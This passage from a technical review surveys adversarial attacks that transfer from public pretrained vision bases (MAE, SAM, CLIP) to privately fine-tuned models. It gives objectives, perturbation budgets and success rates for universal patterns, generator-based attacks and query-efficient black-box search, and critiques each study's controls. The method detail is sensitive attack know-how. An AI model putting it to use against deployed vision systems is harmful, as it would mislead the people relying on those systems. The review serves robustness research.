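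The attack also worked on tasks other than classification. It cut a segmentation model's score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 48.1 to 15.5, and an object detector's average precision from 51.5 to 35.6. Both models were fine-tuned from an MAE base.

None of these tests used an unrelated surrogate, so we can't tell how much of the success came from sharing weights with the target. The success rates are also for models pretrained on ImageNet alone. The 2025 attacks use newer base models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, but where the backbone stays frozen, the results don't help compare ways of fine-tuning.

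### What the base saves an attacker who can also query

An attacker who can send inputs to the private model and see its scores can estimate its gradient from how the scores change with the input. This usually takes many queries, because an image has thousands of pixels. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses the base model to narrow the search.

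The attacker first trains a generator to fool the base model on ImageNet photographs. The generator compresses an image into a short code and turns the code into a perturbation of at most 8 levels. The attacker can use its first output without querying the target. If that fails, the attacker sends the target pairs of images made from codes shifted in opposite directions, and uses the difference in the target's loss to decide which way to adjust the code.

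The attacker can use the base's gradient to choose which directions to try first. The base doesn't predict the private classes, so to compute the gradient, the researchers describe each private class by the base's average predictions for images of that class. For alarm clocks in their art images, the average was 54% analogue clock, 14% stopwatch and 8% wall clock, with the rest spread over other classes. This requires labelled images from the private task, so the attacker must know more than in feature displacement.

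The targets were VGG16 networks fine-tuned to recognise 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles of image. The attacker had either the target's own VGG16 base or a ResNet-50 also trained on ImageNet. The last two columns compare the full method with TREMBA, an earlier method that searches the same kind of code without the surrogate's gradient.

| Images | Surrogate | Fooled before any query | Mean queries without gradient | Mean queries with gradient |
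|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Own base | 65.4% | 78 | 68 |
| Art | ResNet-50 | 20.6% | 420 | 301 |
| Clip art | Own base | 16.0% | 1,021 | 1,018 |
| Clip art | ResNet-50 | 8.3% | 1,182 | 1,157 |
| Product | Own base | 85.6% | 66 | 51 |
| Product | ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 371 | 227 |
| Real world | Own base | 77.6% | 76 | 73 |
| Real world | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 443 | 286 |

The gradient from the target's own base reduced the number of queries by 0.3% to 22%. The gradient from the ResNet-50 reduced it by up to 39%, probably because the first attempt had failed more often and left more searching to do. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the gradient from the target's own base reduced the number of queries by 1% to 24%.

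Using the target's own base reduced the number of queries far more than adding its gradient did. The full method needed about four times as many queries with the ResNet-50 as with the target's own base, except on clip art. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as weights, so shared weights may account for only part of this. Much of the base's benefit also comes from searching the generator's short code. Searching the pixels of the art images directly, still guided by the base's gradient, took 989 queries on average instead of 68 and fooled the target on 51.9% of images instead of 71.6%.

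Clip art was the hardest case for every method, and the researchers suspect this is because it looks least like ImageNet's photographs. A limit of 100 queries per user would stop many attacks on the clip-art model but would do little to protect the product model, which misclassified 85.6% of the test images on the attack's first attempt.

These query counts are also dated, since they come from an earlier generation of convolutional networks. Later displacement attacks on vision transformers compute the whole perturbation on the base model and need no queries to refine it.

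## Can one perturbation work against every model built on the same base?

Feature displacement, like PGD, computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs the image in advance and time to work on it. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The attacker searches for the pattern that does the most damage on average across a large collection of images, within the usual limit on perturbation size.

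A universal pattern suits an attacker who has only the base model. The attacker can compute it as soon as the base's weights are public, before anyone has fine-tuned them, and later try it on every private model built from that base. Adding the pattern to an image takes no further search, so the attacker can also use it on a live video feed. On any one model, however, the best universal pattern can't fool more images than the best perturbations computed separately for each image under the same size limit, because the universal pattern is one of the options for each image.

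### Raising activations in the first layer

Ban and Dong (2022) designed a universal pattern to attack private models made by full fine-tuning in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*. They compared each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that early layers changed least. These layers detect edges and textures, which appear in almost all photographs, so they need little change for a new task. The same trend appeared in a vision transformer, whose blocks are all the same size. This suggests that the trend isn't just due to late ResNet layers having more weights, which could inflate their total change.

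The attack therefore ignores the later layers. It looks for the pattern δ that maximises the average, over many images x, of

‖φ₁(x + δ)‖²

with no entry of δ larger than ε. Here φ₁ is the first layer's output, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of its squared activations. Unlike feature displacement, this objective makes no comparison with the clean image. It simply drives the activations up. In a car classifier, the clean image activated features for tyres and lamps, and the attack raised activations so widely that it masked them.

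Ban and Dong tried two variants. One also raises the second layer's activations, weighted by a constant. The other raises only the first layer's activations but adds images of random noise, with varying brightness and contrast, to the attacker's photographs. The noise is meant to stop the pattern from depending too closely on the statistics of ImageNet, the bases' pretraining data.

They tested models fine-tuned on ten datasets, including photographs of cars, pets, food and birds. The bases were two ResNets trained with SimCLRv2, which trains a model to give altered views of the same photograph similar features, and a vision transformer trained with MAE. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. The table gives the average share of test images that the private models misclassified, including images they misclassified without an attack.

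| Base | No attack | Best earlier attack | First layer | First two layers | First layer with noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 12.3% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Adding a uniform 0.05 to the images raised the error by less than 0.3 points, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern. Random noise would have been a stricter control. As with the Downstream Transfer Attack, the figures slightly overstate the attack's strength, because Ban and Dong reported the best result from four stages of the search.

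The averages hide large differences between tasks. With the ResNet-101 base, the noise-image variant produced an error of 95.0% on pets and 91.8% on birds, but only 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11.4% on house numbers. An older universal attack reached 61.7% on the same CIFAR-10 model. So even the pattern that did best on average was far from working against every model built on the base.

Attacking the first layer isn't always best. On two other ResNet-50 bases, the first-layer attack did worse than the best older method, slightly on the one trained with MoCo (53.9% against 54.3%) and clearly on the one trained with CLIP (81.0% against 89.1%). Adding noise images put it ahead on both. In the Downstream Transfer Attack experiments, late layers worked best for a base trained on labelled images, while none of Ban and Dong's bases learned from class labels.

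The success of attacks on early layers need not conflict with the results of Wang, Yao and colleagues, whose attack on a face model almost always failed at layer 10 of 16. Their attack had to reproduce a second image's features, which is much harder than making activations larger.

### Why the pattern carries over to new tasks

Ban and Dong attribute the transfer to the similarity of the attack's gradients across images. This differs from the alignment between two models' gradients on the same image. If the gradients from most ImageNet photographs change the perturbation in the same direction, the gradients from a private task's photographs probably will too.

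On ResNet-101, the average cosine similarity between gradients for different images was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and below 0.001 for the strongest older attack. The older attack fooled the base model on 94.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 37.4% for the first-layer attack, but it did less damage to the fine-tuned models. An attack's success on the base model can therefore be a poor guide to its success on models fine-tuned from it.

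The explanation works less well for the vision transformer. The first-layer attack and an older feature attack had similar cosines, 0.14 and 0.13, but their average errors on fine-tuned models were 94.0% and 53.4%. Something other than agreement between images must account for most of the difference in error.

With the noise-image variant on ResNet-101, a pattern computed only on random noise came within about 1.5 points of one computed on the best mixture of noise and photographs. An attacker may therefore need the base model's weights but not its pretraining images.

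Further fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness. On STL10, accuracy under attack fell from 55.0% after 5 epochs to 29.0% after 19, while clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the average error caused by the noise-image variant on ResNet-50 models from 77.8% to 30.0%. It also nearly eliminated the differences between attacks. On DTD, a dataset of textures, the first-layer attack produced an error of 50.69%, compared with 48.52% for the best older method. Much of that error would probably have occurred without an attack, since models with standard fine-tuning misclassified 29.4% of clean DTD images, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

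### Training a generator on the encoder

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a different approach, AdvEncoder. It assumes that the attacker has a self-supervised encoder, trained on unlabeled images, but doesn't know its pretraining data or the private task. The attacker needs only a collection of unrelated images.

Instead of adjusting the pattern directly, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce it. The generator always receives the same random input, so it always gives the same pattern. Its loss has three parts:

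1. The first moves each attacked image's features away from those of its clean version, and towards those of other images.
2. The second rewards changes in high-frequency content, meaning fine texture, because classifiers rely heavily on texture.
3. The third penalises large changes, to keep the pattern faint.

When a pattern δ is added to the whole image x, the second part does not depend on x, because a linear filter H that keeps the high frequencies satisfies H(x + δ) − H(x) = H(δ). The attacker therefore looks for a faint, finely textured pattern that also disturbs the encoder's features.

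The pattern could change each pixel by up to 10 levels. Zhou and colleagues also made a universal patch, which covers 3% of the image, or roughly an 11-by-11 square in the bottom right corner of their 64-by-64 images. It can change those pixels by any amount. The patch is visible, but an attacker could print it and place it in front of a camera more easily than the pattern.

The tests covered 14 training methods, each with one encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet. The private tasks were CIFAR-10, STL10, traffic signs and 100 ImageNet classes, and the attacker used either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. On average across these settings, the perturbation succeeded 76% of the time and the patch 91%. The perturbation's success rate ranged from 30.1% to 97.4% and was generally higher when the attacker's images resembled the pretraining data or the private task's images.

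The perturbation moved the features of the attacked images into one cluster, away from those of normal images. A classifier would then tend to give all the attacked images the same label, which on a balanced ten-class task changes about 90% of its answers. For the ImageNet encoders, the patch's success rates on CIFAR-10 and STL10 were mostly near 90%.

The attack also disrupted image retrieval, where a system searches for pictures similar to a given one. For six ImageNet encoders tested on STL10, the perturbation reduced the precision of the top ten results from 63–81% to 22–25%.

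In most of these tests, the private model kept the encoder frozen and added a new final layer. The headline rates come mainly from this setup, which is easier for the attacker than the one Ban and Dong tested. Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned one MoCo v2+ encoder on four tasks, and report that the attack remained effective.

This difference may also explain why Ban and Dong's attack did poorly in a direct comparison. On STL10, across six ImageNet encoders, its three variants averaged between 32% and 42%, compared with 56% for AdvEncoder's perturbation and 49% for an older method that raises activations at every layer. Targeting early layers helps if fine-tuning changes the later ones, but a frozen backbone leaves every layer unchanged. The attacker in this test also used CIFAR-10 images, whereas Ban and Dong had used the base's pretraining images.

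Ban and Dong's success rate includes the mistakes that models make without an attack. Zhou and colleagues' rate must leave most of them out, because some of the older attacks in their comparison scored below 10% even though the private models misclassified about 35% of clean STL10 images.

### Patterns that cross to other encoders

Zhou and colleagues also made perturbations on one encoder and used them against traffic-sign models built on another. They report that the attack transferred effectively whether the encoders differed in pretraining dataset or training method.

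This attack therefore doesn't require the two models to have exactly the same base weights. They needn't share pretraining examples either, since a pattern made on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 could damage a model whose encoder was trained on ImageNet. A finely textured pattern may disturb many convolutional networks in much the same way, whatever their weights.

This weakens any claim that a successful attack on a fine-tuned model proves the model inherited a weakness from its base. It doesn't show that shared weights are useless to the attacker, because Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the attack still works rather than how much weaker it becomes. Random noise with the same fine texture would also be a useful control.

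### Segment Anything and its descendants

Segment Anything (SAM) outlines objects in a photograph, guided by a prompt such as a point or a box. Its image encoder produces features, and a smaller decoder turns them into outlines. Developers have adapted SAM to specialised tasks, usually by fine-tuning the encoder and training a new decoder.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked three models fine-tuned from SAM, using only the public SAM model. Their method, UMI-GRAT, starts from a universal pattern but adjusts it to each image, so the final perturbation isn't universal.

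To find the starting pattern, they used 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SAM's own training data. The pattern has two aims. It should disturb the encoder on most images as it stands, and it should become as damaging as possible after a few further steps on a particular image. For each training image, the method updates the pattern separately for each aim, giving δ₁ and δ₂. It then sets

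δ ← δ + ½(δ₁ − δ) + ½(δ₂ − δ) = ½(δ₁ + δ₂)

so the new pattern is the average of the two. This is a simple form of meta-learning, which looks for a starting point that later steps can improve quickly. The attacker does this work once, in advance.

For each image, the attack first adds a small change that moves its average features closer to those of natural photographs. It then takes ten steps within a budget of 10 levels, using a loss designed to account for the unknown effects of fine-tuning.

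The reason for that loss is easiest to see in an encoder with just two parts, whose slopes are a and b. By the chain rule, the encoder's slope is ab. If fine-tuning changes the two slopes by p and q, the new slope is

(a + p)(b + q) = ab + pb + aq + pq

The attacker can compute only ab. Xia and colleagues imitate the missing terms with random noise scaled by the base's own gradients, and drop products of several changes, such as pq. This leads them to maximise the size of

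Δₘ + (1/(m − 1)) Σ εᵢΔᵢ

Here m is the number of parts in the encoder, Δᵢ is the difference between the attacked and clean features after part i, εᵢ is random noise, and the sum covers every part except the last. The noise makes the perturbation depend less on the base's exact gradient. Real fine-tuning isn't random, so only experimental results can show how useful the method is.

The table compares it with MI-FGSM, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps with momentum, and with the best of the five earlier methods tested, which include MI-FGSM. For the medical model, the score measures overlap with the true organ outlines, so lower values mean more damage. The other rows give errors, so higher values mean more damage.

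| Private task | No attack | MI-FGSM | Best earlier method | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans (overlap) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 25.7 | 5.2 |
| Shadows (error rate) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Camouflaged objects, COD10K (mean error) | 0.025 | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.248 |
| Camouflaged objects, CAMO (mean error) | 0.070 | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Camouflaged objects, CHAMELEON (mean error) | 0.033 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.293 |

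On camouflaged objects, where the photographs resemble SAM's training data, older attacks already transferred well and the new method added little. On CT scans, the new method eliminated nearly all of the model's performance, which older attacks had only reduced.

The universal starting pattern contributed little to that result. Used alone with MI-FGSM, it reduced the CT overlap score from 40.8 to 37.5, while the new loss alone reduced it to 6.3. On camouflaged objects, the starting pattern accounted for nearly all of the small gain. Xia and colleagues conclude that the pattern is most useful when the private model has kept a lot from its base.

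Another possible reason is that the starting pattern was computed on the largest version of SAM, while the medical model came from the smallest, so the two models had no weights in common. But the starting pattern also helped only modestly on the shadow model, which did come from the largest version, so the unfamiliar task probably matters as well.

Tests between the public versions of SAM give some idea of how much an attacker gains from having the target's exact weights. The versions differ in size and share no weights, but they learned from the same data. UMI-GRAT perturbations reduced the largest version's average precision to 0.6% when computed on that version and to 8.4% when computed on the smallest. MI-FGSM perturbations reduced it to 1.5% and 24.2%, respectively. The exact weights helped, but an attacker without them could still do great damage. These tests used the public models,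 so they don't measure how much of the advantage remains after fine-tuning.

### What the attacks assume

| Attack | Largest change | Attacker's images | Private models tested | Same perturbation for every image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong | About 13 levels per pixel | Pretraining images, random noise or both | Fully fine-tuned | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 levels per pixel, or a patch over 3% of the image | Any unlabelled collection | Mostly with a frozen backbone | Yes |
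| Xia and colleagues | 10 levels per pixel | 20,000 general images and the image under attack | Fine-tuned with LoRA or adapters, with a new decoder | No, only the starting pattern |

All three attackers know which base the developer used, but not the private task. During the attack, an attacker with a universal perturbation only has to add it to the image. UMI-GRAT needs a copy of the image and about 0.36 seconds on a fast graphics card, hardly longer than MI-FGSM takes.

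Segmentation results give a rough idea of how much weaker an attack is when it uses the same perturbation for every image. Ban and Dong's universal attack left a segmentation model built on an MAE base with an overlap score of about 39. The Downstream Transfer Attack, which adjusts the perturbation to each image, left another MAE-based model with 15.5, using a smaller perturbation budget. The two attacks also use different objectives and layers, so the shared pattern may not account for the whole gap.

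### Attacks since 2025

*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) presents a universal attack on SAM2, the version of Segment Anything that also handles video. While searching for the perturbation, the attack divides each frame into regions and gives each one a random prompt, because a user may point to any object. It outperformed earlier attacks on six datasets, but it targeted SAM2 itself, not models fine-tuned from it.

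In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give up the single pattern to control the private model's output. The attacker picks one "threat image" and, as in Wang, Yao and colleagues' attack, alters other images so that their features match those of the threat image. One fixed pattern often can't do this, because images start with different features and need different changes to match the same target.

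Lei and colleagues train a generator that takes an image and returns a perturbation made for it. They describe this as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, but the 2018 attack could also aim for a chosen label. The main advance is that the attacker trains the generator once and can then use it on new images without running a separate search for each.

The experiments used ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacker also used CIFAR-10 images, the private model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 100% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, 93.4% on STL10 and 60.8% on a dataset of animal photographs. Training the generator on animal photographs raised the last figure to 97.7%. These figures are averages. With one encoder, the rate on animal photographs was only 21.2% when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images. The high rates were measured on small ResNet-18 encoders and ten-class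 tasks.

Researchers who design defences still treat the older universal attacks as a standard threat. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites Ban and Dong's attack and AdvEncoder as effective even after a developer has tuned the model on local data. It reports that an earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

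## What decides whether an attack on the base survives fine-tuning?

An attack computed on a base model can defeat one fine-tuned model and barely affect another. For example, Ban and Dong's universal pattern made a pet classifier mislabel nearly every image but had little effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same base. The result can depend on the developer's choice of task, amount of training data and how much of the backbone to retrain, as well as on which of the base's layers the attacker targets and how much they change each pixel. Most experiments change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one decided the result.

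### What an attacker gains by knowing the developer's recipe

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing each part of the developer's recipe. They took 21 public backbones, which covered five architectures and nine methods of pretraining without labels, and adapted each one to four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and photographs of pet breeds and of flowers. For each dataset, they either froze the backbone or fine-tuned all of its weights, and added either one new layer or three.

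These choices give 16 models per backbone. The researchers report 352 models in total, slightly more than the 336 this design implies. They used each model in turn as the target and the other models from the same backbone as surrogates. For example, if the target has a frozen backbone and one new layer trained on flowers, a surrogate with the same setup but trained on pets represents an attacker who knows everything except the dataset.

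The researchers attacked with FGSM and PGD, each with and without a chosen wrong label, and report about 20,000 comparisons. Sixteen models per backbone give 240 ordered pairs, or about 5,000 across 21 backbones, so the total probably counts each pair about four times, once for each kind of attack.

To rank the parts of the recipe, they subtracted the transferred attack's success rate from that of a white-box attack. The gap was largest when the surrogate and target differed in tuning mode, with the backbone frozen in only one of them. It was second largest when they differed in dataset, and smallest when they differed in the number of new layers. They show these gaps only in charts, so the order is clearer than the exact sizes.

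The experiment overstates how much an attacker loses by not knowing the tuning mode, because it always gives that attacker the wrong surrogate. There are only two modes, so an attacker who guesses at random would be right half the time, and one who trains a surrogate for each mode would always have a match.

The target's tuning mode seems to matter more than whether the attacker knows it. Attacks on targets with frozen backbones were nearly as successful as white-box attacks. Attacks were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, and knowing more of the training recipe made almost no difference there.

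A separate analysis supports this indirectly. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how uncertain the targets were about their answers and tested whether that uncertainty depended on each part of the recipe. Their F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a value around 1 or below means the grouping explains nothing. On attacked images, it was 1,239 for the target's tuning mode and 0.5 for the surrogate's. On clean images, it was 0.00 for the target's mode. But a model's uncertainty doesn't show whether its answer is right, so these figures don't measure whether the attacks succeeded.

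The success rates reported as numbers are averages for each backbone and dataset. Five of the backbones were trained to add colour to grey photographs, and their results are very different from those of the others.

| Private task | Colourisation backbones | Other backbones | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8–89.9% | 47.7–63.4% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.9–99.0% | 64.4–85.1% | 99% |
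| Flowers | 24.9–27.0% | 25.5–49.8% | about 99% |
| Pets | 49.9–50.1% | 44.1–49.9% | about 97% |

These rates include images that the target misclassifies without an attack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the colourisation models are about as accurate as random guessing. Either the attacks destroyed everything these models had learned, or many of them had learned very little. On flowers, two AlexNets and a ResNet-50 have exactly the same average, 24.91%, which would be unlikely if the attacks exploited weaknesses specific to each backbone. The table is therefore a poor guide to which backbones are safest. The ranking of the recipe's parts is less affected, because the target's ordinary mistakes count in both success rates and mostly cancel in the gap between them.

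### How much the base's weights are worth on their own

Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the backbone directly, using the simplest form of feature displacement, without training a surrogate classifier. They report that this attack beat almost all the surrogate attacks and succeeded nearly as often as white-box attacks, regardless of the target's tuning mode, dataset or number of new layers. On average, it also changed the target's predicted probabilities more than white-box attacks did.

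The researchers also say that the attack on the base beat a strong black-box attack, but the comparison is weak. The black-box attack searched at random for damaging changes and could send the target only 10 queries per image, while the researchers themselves say that such attacks need between 1,000 and 100,000. Beating an attack this limited is little evidence of how dangerous the base's weights are.

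Another experiment was meant to compare the base's weights with the rest of the recipe. The researchers trained two sets of models from one backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, and the sets differed only in batch size. One set served as the targets, and the other as the surrogates available to an attacker who knows the whole recipe but not the target's final weights. On average, displacing the backbone's features worked at least as well as attacking these surrogates, with only marginal differences on pets and flowers.

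Arakelyan and colleagues compared an attacker who had only the backbone's weights with one who also had the recipe, and the experiment suggests that the recipe adds little. They conclude that having the weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about the target, but they fine-tuned the surrogates from the same SwAV backbone as the targets, so both attackers had the weights. To compare the weights with the recipe, the second attacker would have to follow the same recipe from a different backbone.

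The two attacks also had different objectives, one to displace features and the other to raise the classification loss, so a better objective may have made up for a surrogate less like the target. Every surrogate in the study came from the target's own backbone, so the results can't show how much the attacks' success depended on shared weights.

### When a surrogate with a different architecture does more harm

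In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested surrogates that differed from the target's backbone. They attacked more than 20 models built on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and answering questions about images. Their attack divides the image into patches and, at every layer, turns each patch's features away from their clean direction. It ran for 250 steps with a budget of 8 levels and randomly resized the image during the search.

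Each attack was computed on one of two CLIP encoders, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) or ConvNeXt-L (a larger convolutional network). The table gives overlap scores for six segmentation models, where lower scores mean more damage.

| Target | Target's encoder | No attack | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSSeg | ViT-B | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| ZegFormer | ViT-B | 41.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
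| DeOP | ViT-B | 48.7 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| SAN | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| CAT-Seg | ViT-B | 57.4 | 6.6 | 25.2 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | 0.9 |

The surrogate with the wrong architecture harmed ZSSeg and ZegFormer slightly more than the matching surrogate did. The same was true for all five object detectors that use ViT-B/16. On the classes they had trained on, the detectors' average precision fell from 51–57 to 20–23 with the matching surrogate and to 15–22 with the other.

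As with Zhou and colleagues' patterns, a strong attack didn't require shared weights, since ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B/16 share none. ConvNeXt-L may be a better surrogate because it is larger. A model built on CLIP may also process the image with other trained parts, which a convolutional surrogate might resemble more closely.

These results also don't rule out a benefit from shared weights. The mismatched surrogate did better on ZSSeg and ZegFormer by at most two points, while the matching surrogate did better on the other four models by 9 to 25 points. But "matching" here refers only to architecture, and the weights may differ. Hu and colleagues label their surrogates as trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, and developers can choose among several sets of CLIP weights for the same architecture.

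Hu and colleagues also repeated the attack with encoders that had the same architectures but were trained to classify ImageNet photographs instead of matching images with captions. This separates the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. The scores below come from a second set of test images.

| What the surrogate shares with the target | CAT-Seg (ViT-B) | FC-CLIP (ConvNeXt-L) |
|---|---|---|
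| No attack | 46.2 | 63.2 |
| Architecture only | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| Kind of pretraining only | 23.3 | 34.4 |
| Both | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Sharing either the architecture or the pretraining reduced the score by between a third and a half, and sharing both reduced it nearly to zero. Identical weights would explain the larger drop from sharing both, but so might the combination of architecture and pretraining.

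The effect of random resizing hints that FC-CLIP's encoder had the same weights as the surrogate. Resizing keeps an attack from fitting its surrogate too closely. It made the ConvNeXt-L attack on CAT-Seg much stronger, lowering the score from 40.8 to 23.3, but it didn't help against FC-CLIP, whose score was 0.0 without resizing and 0.6 with it. Fitting the surrogate closely doesn't weaken an attack if the target contains the same encoder.

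The best control would be a second CLIP encoder with the same architecture and training images but a new seed. Lei and colleagues came close with small ResNet-18 encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10 but by different methods. They trained a perturbation generator on one encoder, then attacked classifiers built on the same encoder or on one of the others. With the same encoder, the target gave the attacker's chosen label for 100% of images. With different encoders, the average was 73%, and pairs ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. Sharing the exact weights therefore made the attack more reliable, though part of the difference may come from the change in training method. The targets' encoders were also frozen, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

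### How large the effect of each factor is

The table lists the gaps researchers have reported for each factor. The rows use different attacks and measures, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared directly.

| Factor | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning method | DINOv2 frozen / LoRA / fully tuned on ImageNet (Pulfer and colleagues) | Accuracy under attack | 0.2% / 10.4% / 92.4% |
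| Tuning method | Six ResNet-18 encoders frozen / fully tuned on STL10 (Lei and colleagues) | Attacker's chosen label | 99.9% / 97.2% |
| Tuning method | Three vision transformers with LoRA / fully tuned, ten datasets (Zheng and colleagues) | Images misclassified | 95.2% / 93.1% |
| Length of tuning | 5 / 19 epochs on STL10 (Ban and Dong) | Accuracy under attack | 55.0% / 29.0% |
| Private task | CIFAR-100 / flowers, ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR (Arakelyan and colleagues) | Images misclassified | 65.9% / 30.3% |
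| Layer attacked | Middle / last / all, on FC-CLIP (Hu and colleagues) | Overlap score, 63.2 without attack | 47.5 / 2.8 / 0.6 |
| Budget | Root-mean-square change of 1.4 / 2.6 / 4.5 levels (Pulfer and colleagues) | Correct answers, 76.9% without attack | 53.4% / 41.6% / 28.5% |

### Frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned backbones

The first row of the table comes from the cleanest comparison, because only the tuning method changed. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers on ImageNet, once with LoRA and once in full, and attacked both versions using only the original public model. They tested on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

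LoRA gave little protection. Under feature displacement, accuracy with LoRA was 15.6% for MAE and 14.0% for MSN, a model that learns from partly hidden images, compared with 87.3% and 84.5% with full fine-tuning. An ordinary attack through a classifier trained on the original backbone did somewhat more damage to the fully tuned MAE and MSN models, reducing their accuracy to 77.1% and 75.7%, but DINOv2 still had 92.0% accuracy. Full fine-tuning protected the models against both kinds of attack.

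In the other two rows on tuning method, full fine-tuning gave almost no protection. Lei and colleagues let the encoders' weights change during tuning, yet the targeted attack still nearly always worked. Most of the small fall in its success rate came from one encoder, ReSSL, where the rate dropped from 98.9% to 70.7% when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images. The choice of encoders favoured the attack, though, because the tuning test covered six of the study's ten encoders and left out the three that had been hardest to attack on STL10 when frozen.

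Lei and colleagues explain their result by saying that a well-trained encoder hardly changes during fine-tuning, but they don't report how far its weights moved. If they are right, their fully tuned models were nearly the same as models with a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning can leave a backbone almost unchanged, so knowing that a model was fully tuned is not enough to predict well whether an attack will survive.

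Hu and colleagues tested a related case in the opposite direction, attacking FC-CLIP with a surrogate that had been fine-tuned. The surrogate was a ConvNeXt-L trained on captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. FC-CLIP's score fell to 1.6, compared with 0.6 when the surrogate hadn't been fine-tuned. So fine-tuning on ImageNet doesn't always reduce transfer as much as it did for Pulfer and colleagues.

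### Tuning data and the distance between tasks

Comparisons between studies give some support to the idea that fine-tuning on more data erases more of what the private model inherited. Few attacks survived full fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, while most survived on STL10, which has only 5,000 labelled ones. However, none of these studies varied the number of training images while keeping everything else fixed.

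Two results count against the simple rule that attacks succeed less often after longer fine-tuning or with more data. Ban and Dong's models became easier to attack as tuning on STL10 continued. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on models fine-tuned on the flower and pet datasets than on CIFAR-10, although those datasets have at most a few thousand training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. A direct test of the effect of dataset size would fine-tune the same base on random subsets of ImageNet, from a thousand images to a million, with the same number of training steps each time.

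One meaning of the distance between tasks is how far the private task is from the images the base was trained on. Earlier experiments with digits suggested that attacks survive better when the two are close, but closeness alone does not ensure that they survive. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned MAE and MSN on ImageNet photographs that the models had already seen in pretraining, and full fine-tuning still defeated most of the attack.

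The other factor is how far the attacker's task or images are from the private ones. When an attacker trains a surrogate classifier, using the wrong dataset weakens the attack considerably, at least against frozen backbones. An attack on the backbone's features needs no surrogate classifier, but the attacker's images can still matter. Lei and colleagues' generator worked far better on animal photographs when it was trained on such photographs than when it was trained on CIFAR-10 images. Training it on STL10 images, which are larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10's, raised the success rate to 88.6% and closed about three quarters of that gap.

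### Layers and perturbation budgets

The best layer to attack depends on which layers fine-tuning changes least. FC-CLIP keeps its encoder frozen, so the parts after the encoder receive the same final features that the attacker computes. Attacking the last layer alone therefore did nearly as much damage as attacking every layer, while attacking a middle layer did little. Ban and Dong found that early layers were the best targets in fully fine-tuned models, where those layers changed least.

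An attacker who doesn't know the tuning method can attack every layer, which was the strongest option in all of the tests by Hu and colleagues. They note that some private models take features from the middle of the encoder, so the attacker can't assume that only the last layer matters. Against CAT-Seg, attacking one middle layer of ViT-B/16 left a score of 10.2, while attacking all layers left 4.2. Their figures for attacking only the last layer of this encoder are less reliable, because six of the seven also appear in another table as results for a different experiment. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

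Pulfer and colleagues' attack displaced the backbone's final features, and full fine-tuning tends to change late features most. This choice of layer may be one reason why full fine-tuning protected their models so well. It is unlikely to be the only reason, because the older single-layer attack that Zheng and colleagues tested still fooled fully tuned models most of the time.

The budgets also differed greatly. Pulfer and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 levels. Zheng and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 10 levels, so their root-mean-square change could be almost four times as large. Ban and Dong allowed about 13 levels. Studies in which attacks survived full fine-tuning tended to allow larger changes, although Arakelyan and colleagues and Lei and colleagues don't state their budgets.

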